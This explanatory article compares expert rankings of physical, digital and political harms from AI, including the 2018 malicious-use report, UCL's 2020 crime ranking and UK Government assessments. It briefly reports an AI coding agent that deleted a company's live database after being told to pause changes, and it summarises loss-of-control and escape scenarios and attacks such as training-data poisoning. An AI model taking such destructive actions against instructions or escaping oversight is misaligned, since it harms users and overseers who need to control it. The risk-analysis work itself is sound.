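# Physical harm from AI compared with digital and political harm: how experts rank the risks

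## What counts as physical, digital and political harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people used to think required intelligence, such as recognising a face, writing an essay or steering a car. It can also hurt people. A driverless car can run someone over, a scammer can use a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, and a fake video can mislead voters. Nobody has the money or attention to guard against all these dangers equally, so since about 2018 researchers and governments have asked experts which should come first, often under the headings of physical, digital and political harm.

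Experts disagree about how to rank these risks. Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, but much of it is more about definitions, such as whether a death that follows a computer attack counts as physical or digital harm, whether accidents count at all, and whether "first" means the most likely danger or the worst one.

### The three kinds of harm

Physical harm is death, bodily injury or damage to physical things, however it is caused. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is a clear example.

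Digital harm is loss that comes through computer systems and data, such as intrusion, fraud or theft of information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes criminals who used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malicious software.

Political harm is damage to elections, public debate, civil rights or the distribution of power. For example, before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) circulated on social media with the false claim that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

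Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) popularised the division of AI harm into physical, digital and political in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that the categories overlap, since hackers can attack a machine and injure the people near it. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* uses the same three domains and also calls them overlapping. The overlap is large enough to change how the risks are ranked.

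### Sorting by channel or by effect

In June 2024 criminals used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to attack Synnovis, which manages laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The trust that runs King's College Hospital later confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly, and it listed a long wait for a blood test result among the contributing factors.

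By its channel, meaning the route the harm took, this event is digital: the attackers touched nothing but computers. By its effect it is physical, because someone died. (The BBC's account does not mention AI. The case is relevant because an attacker with AI help would take the same route.)

Hospital cyberattacks other than the one on Synnovis have also harmed patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 316 harms, drawn from 59 studies from 13 countries and from Reddit posts by patients and staff. That total calls for some caution, because more than half of it comes from Reddit and it mixes actual injuries with risks that the clinicians on the team judged serious. The review's firmer figures come from a study of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, which found that inpatient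 deaths rose by 34 to 38% while systems were down. The study estimated that 69 to 76 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, died as a result.

The review also describes attacks through the same channel that had quite different effects. One gang stole and published nude medical photographs of breast cancer patients, which is a cruel digital harm but not a bodily injury. In Finland, someone stole psychotherapy notes and blackmailed the patients with them, which contributed to a suicide.

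Someone who sorts harms by channel files all of these under "digital", and may rank digital threats first partly because people die when hospitals lose their computers. Someone who sorts by effect can rank physical harm higher on the same evidence. Neither has made an error, but their rankings measure different things.

The sections below classify each harm by its effect and also name the channel it came through. The Synnovis death is a physical harm through a digital channel, while the theft of patient data in the same attack is a digital harm. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines a "serious incident" by what it leads to, "directly or indirectly": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

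Sorting by effect has two drawbacks. It is often less useful for prevention than sorting by channel, since a hospital needs the same backups whether the attacker wants money or chaos. One event can also have several effects. The World Internet Conference files each risk under its primary impact, which keeps the list short but requires someone to decide which impact is primary. Recording each effect separately avoids that decision, but one event can then appear under more than one heading, so adding up the totals can overcount events.

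Any chain of consequences probably leads to an injury if it is followed far enough. For example, a false video angers a crowd, the crowd riots, and someone gets hurt. A sensible limit is to count a later effect only when someone has evidence tying it to the event, as the hospital trust in London did, and not when the link is only imaginable.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The same harm can have different causes, which call for very different precautions. If a city loses power, a hacker may have used AI to break into the grid. An AI system that runs the grid may instead have overloaded a line because it failed to detect that the line needed repair, or it may have knowingly cut the power against the wishes of the people who built it.

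*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides AI risks into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. In misuse, the user intends the harm. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues warn that these areas overlap, and they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias the system picked up in training.

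That broad sense makes some real cases hard to classify. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. This could be misalignment, because the agent went against an instruction, or a mistake, if it didn't understand what the deletion would do. "Accident" seems the safer label until there is more evidence.

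Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that merely disobeys falls well short of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that loss of control need not begin with a malfunction, since people could release such a system on purpose or AI systems could gradually gain economic and governmental influence. The evidence it gathers concerns individual abilities that would help a system escape control, and does not show that current systems could bring about the whole scenario.

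Many rankings cover little besides misuse. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and conflicts that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. The UK Government defines a threat as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent, though its wider discussion of risks includes mishaps. Both the UK Government and the World Internet Conference exclude military uses, one of the more obvious ways AI could kill people.

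A ranking that covers only misuse leaves out unintended harms, such as those from a biased benefits system or an ordinary car crash. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the published literature, gives a rough idea of what such a ranking misses, because it classifies each risk by who or what causes it and whether it is intentional. Risks listed under malicious use are classified as human and intentional. Unfair discrimination and false information mostly appear as unintended results of AI systems, while loss of privacy and over-reliance on AI appear in every combination of cause and intent. These are counts of risks described in the literature, so they don't measure how common each harm is. Compared with a record of all AI incidents, a misuse-only ranking may seem to neglect physical harm simply because the rankers never considered the crashes.

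### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Likelihood is the probability that a specified event happens within a specified period. "A cyberattack is likely" is too vague to assess because it specifies neither the attack nor the period. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened, measured on a stated scale such as money lost, lives lost, or levels ranging from individual harm to human extinction.

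Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of probability and severity, as does the AI Act. Neither definition specifies how to combine them, but the usual method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

Suppose a wave of AI-assisted fraud has a 90% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 billion, for an expected cost of $0.9 billion. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack would kill a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the severity of the attack is $10 trillion. Which risk ranks higher by expected cost then depends on how likely the attack is.

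| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected cost of the attack | Expected cost of the fraud | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | $50 billion | $0.9 billion | Attack |
| 0.009% (about 1 in 11,000) | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | Tie |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | Fraud |

Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough to tell which row is right. Even a century without an attack would not rule out the top row, because if the chance were 1 in 200 every year, a century would pass without an attack about 60% of the time. AI that could help with such an attack has existed for far less than a century. Verbal estimates are too broad to help. In the UK Government's scale of probability terms, "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, which includes all three rows and much higher probabilities. At 5%, the attack would have an expected cost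 of $500 billion.

The other numbers affect the result less. If the fraud were certain, its expected cost would rise by only $0.1 billion. If each life counted as $5 million, the break-even point would double from 0.009% to 0.018%, which is small compared with the hundredfold gap between the top and bottom rows.

Asking a group of experts does not remove the difficulty either, because someone must decide how to combine their answers. Suppose nine experts put the probability of the attack at 0.005% and one puts it at 0.5%. Nine of the ten would rank the fraud first, and so would anyone using the median, or middle, estimate. But the average estimate is about 0.055%, which gives the attack an expected cost of about $5.5 billion and puts it well ahead of the fraud.

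Political harm is hard to include in a ranking by expected harm. Fraud losses can be measured in money, and regulators put money values on lives, but there is no obvious figure for the harm done when some voters wrongly believe that a candidate has withdrawn. Anyone who ranks by expected harm has to invent a figure for political harm or leave it blank, and leaving it blank tends to put it at the bottom of the ranking.

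### What AI adds

The example so far attributes all the harm from each event to AI, which overstates some threats relative to others. Fraudsters, for instance, were already succeeding before AI. Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what other tools already provide.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to estimate risk from AI. The modeller first estimates the risk with little or no AI, based on how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each success does. Experts then judge how much a given level of AI ability, as measured by tests, would change those numbers. A computer simulation draws many samples from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible results. The method makes the assumptions visible, but it still depends on expert judgement, so any errors the experts make carry through to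 the results.

Even the unit used to measure uplift varies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures uplift in an attack's efficacy as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the expected damage with an AI assistant available minus the expected damage without one. Companies sometimes give no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promises extra safeguards once its AI gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" without defining how much is material.

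In the invented example with the attack's probability at 0.005%, if the fraud would have had an 85% chance without AI and the attack a 0.0025% chance, AI adds $50 million to the expected cost of the fraud and $250 million to that of the attack. The attack then ranks first by the harm AI adds, although the fraud still ranks first by total expected harm. A government that wants to protect its citizens may reasonably care about the total, while a company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to consider the harm AI adds.

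### Other rules for putting threats in order

Some people rank threats by likelihood alone. This method ranks digital harm, especially fraud, and political deepfakes higher because they already happen. It also ranks well-studied risks higher. Bengio and colleagues note that there is now robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, while the evidence for other risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A danger can therefore rank low either because it is improbable or because nobody has found a good way to measure it.

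Ranking risks by their worst case favours mass-casualty attacks and loss of control. In the example, the attack would rank first whether its probability was 0.5%, 0.005% or one in a billion. The weakness of this rule is that, without a minimum probability, a larger catastrophe always ranks first, even if someone has only imagined it.

A third approach ranks harms by how hard they are to undo. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) favour it because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Shah and colleagues likewise argue that severe harms call for preparation before clear evidence arrives. This rule places death above fraud, since fraud victims can get their money back, but it also needs some measure of scale, because a single death is as irreversible as a million. Grey and Segerie use the scale of civilisation, and count a stable totalitarian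 regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside extinction. By that standard a permanent dictatorship, which is a political harm, outranks the hypothetical attack that kills a million people, because humanity as a whole would recover from the attack.

The World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly, and testing before release for those that would be widespread and hard to reverse. It does not set a single order of response for all dangers.

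## The first expert rankings, 2017 to 2020

The best-known early survey of how people might misuse AI, published by Brundage and colleagues in 2018, described 19 scenarios but did not rank them. In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) brought together 31 people to rank a similar set of threats, and they ranked faked audio and video highest. One physical threat, the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, was also in the highest of three tiers, while attack drones were in the middle tier and burglar robots in the lowest. These placements depended heavily on the scoring rule, which gave no extra weight to catastrophic harm if a crime looked hard to carry out and easy to stop.

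### A workshop that voted on remedies

The 2018 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The workshop's chairs were Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They invited specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The 36 listed participants came mostly from universities, research institutes and technology companies, and none came from a police force.

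On the first day of the workshop, participants heard talks that mainly covered risks few people had explored, and then discussed scenarios and defences in groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on countermeasures rather than threats, picking out those that seemed useful and tractable to decide what the report should focus on. The 26 authors then wrote the report from the workshop notes and their own research. They still disagreed with one another on many points, and they offered the scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

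The focus on unexplored risks is another reason not to treat the list as a ranking. A fairly small danger could be included because people had overlooked it.

The authors considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, so their horizon ended in early 2023. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke of the next five to ten years in the University of Cambridge's announcement, which would extend the horizon to 2028.

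### Why AI changes the threats

Much of the 2018 report's argument concerns cost and scale. A trained AI system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power lets it do the task many more times. This would help criminals with phishing, which means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted source, such as a bank, to get a password or money. A criminal can send one crude message to a million people, nearly all of whom will ignore it, or spend hours researching one person and writing a message that fits (spear phishing). Software that does the research and writing removes most of that trade-off. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests, and a high share of the targets clicked on the link.

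AI also lets attackers stay far from their victims. An assassin with a handgun has to get close to the victim and then escape, while someone who sends an autonomous weapon can stay anonymous and never has to see the victim. Brundage and colleagues thought this could make more people willing to attack. They cited military drone operators, who watch their distant targets on a screen and frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This suggests that watching a killing is hard on people even from far away, but it is weaker evidence that many more people would kill if they didn't have to watch.

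Some attacks need abilities that people lack. No team of pilots could choose a path for every drone in a swarm of thousands, and few people can imitate a stranger's voice, but software may be able to do both.

The last reason is that AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make software misread it, although a human would still easily recognise it. If one server controls many robots, or if they all run the same program, a single attack could make all of them fail at once. The paper's worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could turn them on civilians or on their own side.

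These reasons don't apply equally to physical, digital and political harm. AI software spreads quickly, and other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. A physical attacker still has to buy a drone and find explosives, which developed countries restrict fairly well. This suggests that digital and political attacks would grow first. But physical attacks are harder to defend against, which is a reason to worry more about them. Google can protect a huge number of people by improving one spam filter, whereas a drone can strike anywhere, and nobody can afford to put radar, nets and lasers everywhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected the gap between physical attacks and defences to widen in the near term.

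In their overall assessment, they also thought it would probably be much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers and machines from hacking, which is a reason to worry about fraud and propaganda. They thought the largest harms, such as an attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely, because the organisations with most to lose would put defences in place first. They did not say how much weight each of these remarks deserves, so a reader would have to decide that to build a ranking from them.

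### The scenarios

The 19 scenarios fall under the headings of digital, physical and political security. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a later Trend Micro report on AI crime, uses the same headings for its threats.

In the eight digital scenarios, AI writes messages in the style of a victim's real contacts, finds unknown flaws in software, and talks to ransomware victims on the criminals' behalf. Criminals also use it to estimate from people's online behaviour who is rich and likely to pay. Other attackers target AI systems themselves, by corrupting their training data or by sending them enough queries to work out how to copy them. A short story in the report follows ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices and forces tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. The countermeasures then disable millions more devices, and heating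 and lighting systems fail around the world, so the digital attack has physical effects too.

The six political scenarios include states that automatically search surveillance footage to suppress dissent, realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory comments, and false messages that target individual voters in swing districts. Propagandists could also use bots to post so much noise that real information becomes hard to find. In the accompanying story, police visit a man who has written angry posts and ordered smoke bombs for a protest, because software has flagged him as a threat.

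There are five physical scenarios:

- Terrorists repurpose commercial products, for example by using drones or driverless vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes.
- Automation gives unskilled people the abilities of experts, as with a long-range rifle that aims itself.
- One person does the damage of many by launching a large number of armed drones.
- Swarms of robots coordinate at machine speed to watch an area or attack it.
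- Attackers strike from further away in time and space, even where no radio signal can reach the weapon.

In the story for this group, a cleaning robot enters a ministry in Berlin behind the ministry's own robots, which are the same model. It sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone paid cash, but can trace it no further. The story combines several of the authors' worries, since the killer is anonymous, far away, and using a product that hundreds of other people buy every week.

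### Which physical scenarios have come true

Terrorists had already used drones when the report appeared, so this scenario partly described the present. Brundage and colleagues cite attacks by Islamic State and Hamas, though people controlled those drones. In August 2018, after the report came out, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking.

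Autonomy was the newer part of the prediction, and the clearest examples of it come from states. Armies in Ukraine have used drones with software that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link, much like the scenario's weapons that work where no signal reaches. In 2020 Israeli agents reportedly killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled machine gun whose software corrected the aim. The gun resembles the self-aiming rifle, but the agents were highly skilled, unlike the attacker in the scenario. There seems to be no documented case of one person launching a large swarm of armed autonomous drones.

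No one seems to have used a hijacked driverless car as a weapon either. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) still treated hacked cars that drive themselves away, and robot dogs that burgle homes, as crimes of the future. Thorvaldsen (2026), in *Robotaxis are coming to London*, warned that a hacker could take over a whole fleet and drive it at people. The hacks he cites let intruders track cars, unlock them, and start or switch off their engines, but none involved steering a car into a crowd. He would have had good reason to mention one that did, because he runs a company that sells software for managing connected devices and has a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger.

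The digital scenarios came true sooner. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. By 2026, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### How UCL ranked AI crimes

In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) set out to rank the threats, which the 2018 report had not done. They first collected examples from academic papers, news and current affairs, and from fiction and popular culture, which they regarded as a sign of what people were worried about. They then held a two-day workshop in February 2019 with funding from UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime.

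Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, 10 from the public sector and 7 from private companies. The public-sector delegates included people from the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, so this workshop had the police expertise that the Oxford one lacked. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034, three times as far as the 2018 report did. An act could count as a crime even if no law yet forbade it, on the assumption that laws would adapt.

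The delegates worked in groups of four to six people with mixed backgrounds, and each group ranked the crimes by Q-sort. In a Q-sort, people place items on a grid that has few squares at the ends and many in the middle. Each group wrote the name of each crime on a sticky note and put it on one of the 16 squares in the UCL grid.

| Score of the column | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
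| Squares in the column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The grid's shape saves time by letting people leave the middle roughly sorted. They usually find it easy to say which crime is worst and which is most trivial, but hard to say whether the eighth is worse than the ninth. The shape also makes the results purely relative. A group that thought every crime on the list was a disaster would produce the same spread of scores as one that thought they were all a nuisance.

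Each group filled in a separate grid for each of four dimensions:

- Harm is the damage to victims or to society, including terror and loss of trust in institutions.
- Profit is how far the criminal achieves the aim, whether that is money, terror or ruining someone's reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Defeatability is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

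The name "defeatability" is misleading, because a crime that scores high on it is hard to defeat. The organisers told the groups to judge each dimension separately. For example, the groups had to assume that a crime had succeeded when they rated its harm.

### The score

The researchers averaged the groups' column scores for each crime. They then standardised the averages within each dimension, so that 0 meant an average crime and 1 meant one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above it. Finally they combined the four numbers into a single score:

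score = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands in for the likelihood that someone could carry out the crime successfully, and the second for how bad its effects would be. The score is the lower of the two sums ("min"), so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Crime | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm | Profit | Achievability + defeatability | Harm + profit | Score |
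|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Phishing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Attack with a driverless car | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The drone attack has the highest harm plus profit of the three but ranks last because it is easy to stop. Doubling its harm from 1.6 to 3.2 would leave its score at −0.9. It would match phishing's score only if it became much harder to stop, with a defeatability of 0.8 instead of −1.2.

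This is very different from ranking by expected harm, where a large enough death toll can outweigh a low probability. The researchers could not have multiplied their two sums to get something like expected harm, because below-average crimes have negative scores. Two negatives multiply to a positive, so a crime that was both difficult and harmless could outrank an average one. The grid also hides differences in size, since a crime that could kill a million people might sit only one column away from one that could kill a hundred.

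Counting profit as part of the impact is more debatable. A thief's profit overlaps with the victim's loss, and a large profit arguably suggests that the crime will be more common rather than more damaging. In the invented example, most of phishing's impact comes from profit. Without profit, phishing's score would fall from 1.1 to 0.2, still above the drone's but below the driverless car's, which would remain 0.9.

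### Where the physical crimes fell

The next table lists the crimes by tier and splits them into two columns by their likely effects. The columns are not part of the UCL ranking.

| Tier | Crimes with a physical side | Mainly digital, financial or political crimes |
|---|---|---|
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons; disrupting AI-controlled systems | Audio and video impersonation; tailored phishing; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
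| Medium | Military robots in criminal hands; autonomous attack drones | Fraudulent "AI" products; corrupting training data; cyberattacks that learn; locking people out of online services; tricking face recognition; manipulating markets |
| Low | Burglar robots; AI-assisted stalking | Exploiting biased algorithms; evading AI detection; fake reviews; forged art or music |

The table has 20 crimes. The article's abstract and its account of the ratings give the number as 18, but its later descriptions cover 20. University College London's press release for the study, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives 20, as does *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), a summary by a member of UCL's policy staff. The researchers merged crimes they considered similar enough, which may explain the difference.

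Impersonation scored high on all four dimensions and came first overall. Caldwell and colleagues say that crimes in the same column of their chart are of comparable concern, so the order of the other crimes within a tier means little. Driverless vehicles' position as second in the list therefore doesn't mean that they ranked second.

Disrupting AI-controlled systems is the other high-ranking threat with physical effects. The delegates imagined attackers causing power cuts, traffic gridlock or a breakdown in food deliveries. The attack itself is digital, so if crimes are classified by the means of attack, only one physical threat made the top tier. Disruption scored high for harm, profit and difficulty of defence, but lower for achievability, because an attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of the system or even access to it.

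### Why driverless cars ranked above drones and burglar robots

Vehicle attacks were already familiar by 2019. In Nice in July 2016, one man drove a 20-ton rental truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. CNN's *Terrorist Attacks by Vehicle Fast Facts* (2026) lists that attack among others from 2006 to June 2017, all with a person at the wheel. The delegates worried that driverless cars would remove the need to recruit drivers, so one person could mount several attacks or send many vehicles at once.

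They rated such attacks as very harmful and highly achievable, although fully driverless cars were not yet available and an attacker would have to override their safety systems. They also considered the attacks relatively easy to stop, because the barriers and traffic restrictions that block ordinary cars also block driverless ones. In the formula, the high achievability made up for the ease of stopping them, as in the invented example.

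Autonomous attack drones were also rated high for harm, and they lost points for the same reason, since physical barriers offer protection in many places. Barriers alone can't explain why the cars ranked a tier higher. Most likely, the delegates thought the cars were more achievable. That is a little surprising, because criminals were already using drones to fly drugs into prisons, while nobody could yet buy a driverless car. The 15-year horizon may have favoured the cars, because manufacturers were racing to build them.

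The danger of such an attack also depends on how much it adds to what terrorists can already do. In a 2010 magazine, al-Qaeda told recruits to use a pickup truck as a weapon, and the attackers on CNN's list needed no hacking skills. For one attack on one crowd, a hijacked driverless car offers a terrorist little advantage over a rented truck and may be more trouble. The extra danger comes from attacks with many cars at once and from attackers who survive to try again. The UCL method rated the crime as a whole, so it did not separate this extra danger from the existing danger.

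Burglar robots are small machines that slip through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open the door for a human thief. The delegates thought they were easier to achieve than more ambitious robots, but each one enables only a small, local crime, and a cage behind the letterbox stops the robot.

Stalking ranked low because, as Greatrix explains, it can be extremely damaging to the victim but does not operate at scale. This reason is harder to accept, because even if each stalker follows only one person, 100,000 stalkers using the same software could have 100,000 victims. The UCL researchers stressed that criminals can copy, share and sell digital techniques, and this applies to stalking software as much as to phishing kits. The harm rating seems to measure how many people a single offender can reach, which is a poor guide to how many people will be harmed in total.

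Caldwell and colleagues noted that delegates typically rated severe harm to one person below harm to large numbers of people, even when the wider harm was milder or poorly defined. Physical crimes tend to rank lower by this standard because each attack usually needs a machine in the right place. Driverless cars were the exception because the delegates could imagine attacks using a whole fleet.

### How far to trust the ranking

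The ranking drew on 31 people but far fewer independent opinions, because each group agreed on one grid per dimension. The researchers report six groups in the article's text but five in the caption of its main chart. Six is more likely, since five groups of at most six people can't hold 31 delegates. If one of six groups had moved a crime from one end of the grid to the other, the crime's average would have changed by a full column. The researchers acknowledged that they had too little data to analyse the differences between groups in detail. The grid's 16 squares were also too few to hold every crime, so some averages may draw on fewer groups than others.

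The groups discussed each crime until they reached a joint assessment. This was valuable because police officers and computer scientists could correct each other. But confident or senior people could also sway the rest, and there is no separate record of individual opinions to show whether they did.

Most delegates were based in the UK, apart from three from Polish companies. This probably mattered most for the ratings of how easy an attack is to stop, which decided the drones' ranking. A delegate who pictures central London, with its police and barriers, may reasonably think that an attack drone is easy to stop. Someone from a city without them might disagree, and under the min rule that single rating could move drones into a higher tier.

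The categories were also uneven in breadth, as Caldwell and colleagues admitted. "Burglar robots" covers one kind of machine doing one job, while "disrupting AI-controlled systems" covers everything from a traffic jam to a national power cut, and a group rating it may have the power cut in mind. A broad category is likely to seem more harmful and more achievable than a narrow one because it includes more ways to go wrong. Merging categories can also distort the results. The researchers combined "drone swarms" with "autonomous attack drones" and averaged their ranks, so if delegates feared swarms much more than single drones, the final ranking would not show it.

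News coverage may also have influenced the rankings. During the workshop, a story broke about a new text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, and the researchers cite it as support for rating AI-written fake news as highly achievable. They also say that worries about election interference and disinformation shaped the discussions. But the news can't explain the whole ranking, because attack drones finished in the middle tier even though drone sightings had closed Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, just two months before the workshop.

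The top tier has a mixed record so far. The delegates' first choice was a good one. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a British workshop in March 2025, describes criminals using deepfake video to obtain fraudulent bank transfers, and reports that losses from some AI crimes have reached tens of millions of pounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content well documented, though it has little systematic data on how common or severe they are. It describes the use of AI to manipulate people as real but not yet widespread, which is less than a top-tier rating for fake news might suggest. Driverless cars have not yet been used in an attack, but eight years remain of the 15 that the delegates considered.

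Even a perfect ranking of concern would not show governments where to spend money, because they may achieve little against a crime that is terrible but nearly impossible to stop. In a separate chart, Caldwell and colleagues plotted each crime's harm or profit against the difficulty of defeating it, and suggested that the best targets for intervention are crimes that are harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Attack drones and driverless vehicles both fit that description. Both ranked lower for concern because they are easier to stop, which is also a good reason to put barriers up early.

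## How generative AI was assessed in 2023

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it popular. In October 2023, the UK Government judged that digital risks were the most likely and would have the highest impact up to 2025, that political risks would grow to match them, and that physical risks would probably rise as more infrastructure used AI. For *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed experts, many of whom worried more about careless use than about attackers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023 about which dangers deserve concern, and false information ranked first.

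None of the three assessments ranked physical attacks highest. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams asked different questions and the two British teams probably used some of the same evidence.

### The UK Government's ranking

The UK Government published its paper a week before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The paper draws on published and new research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. Access to intelligence is an advantage, since spies and police may know what criminals are doing with AI long before anyone publishes it. But the paper doesn't list its sources, say how many experts contributed or explain how officials reached their ranking. Readers therefore can't check the ranking in the way they can recalculate the UCL scores under a different formula.

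Digital risks, which here include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, ranked first for both likelihood and impact. They therefore come first whether the officials use either measure alone or multiply the two. However, the officials gave no scale for impact. If "impact" means the total damage from all the fraud in the country, it already includes how often fraud happens, so multiplying it by likelihood counts likelihood twice.

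Political risks were forecast to become "as significant as digital risks" by 2025, putting the two in joint first place. Physical risks would rise as organisations built generative AI into critical infrastructure and buildings, where poor controls could lead to failures or give attackers a way in. Much of this physical harm would therefore come through digital systems, and classifying it by that route would place it among the top-ranked digital risks.

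The officials were less worried about terrorists using AI to plan sophisticated physical attacks, because such attacks depend on physical supply chains. Building a chemical weapon takes ingredients, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing), while fraud takes only a convincing message or voice. The officials added that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI could make them fall faster.

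The need for a special supply chain is a good reason to expect fraud before chemical weapons, but it doesn't apply to every physical attack. Driving a car into a crowd or breaking into a power company's computers doesn't require one. The officials also forecast only that supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment", which would be true even if they stopped just half of the attempts.

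The exclusion of military uses, which the officials did not explain, also makes the physical category look smaller.

The summit's agenda followed a different order. According to the UK Government press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the summit would focus on loss of control and on misuse such as cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. Crime and election disruption were also on the agenda, but less prominently. The two orders may be compatible. The ranking looked about 18 months ahead, while one of two companion papers described scenarios out to 2030, and a summit may sensibly focus on the worst dangers even if others will come sooner.

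### What "unlikely" means

The officials attached words such as "likely" to many of their forecasts, and gave each word a numerical range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scale matters most for "unlikely", which many people would read as "it won't happen". The officials thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on their scale means a 25 to 35% chance that it would. A bank that ignored the risk because of the word "unlikely" would have misunderstood the warning.

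The scale doesn't help with the ranking of the three domains, because "most likely" compares them without giving a probability for each. Digital harm could be 90% likely and physical harm either 80% or 10%. Nobody can work out the expected harm from each domain without those probabilities and a scale for impact.

### What the Turing Institute's experts feared

Janjeva and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from universities, government, industry and civil society between June and September 2023. They chose people who knew the subject, then asked them to suggest others. This is a quick way to find specialists, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. The researchers also held a closed workshop on terrorism in October. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers mostly attribute views to "many" or "most" interviewees, so it is hard to tell how many people held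 each view.

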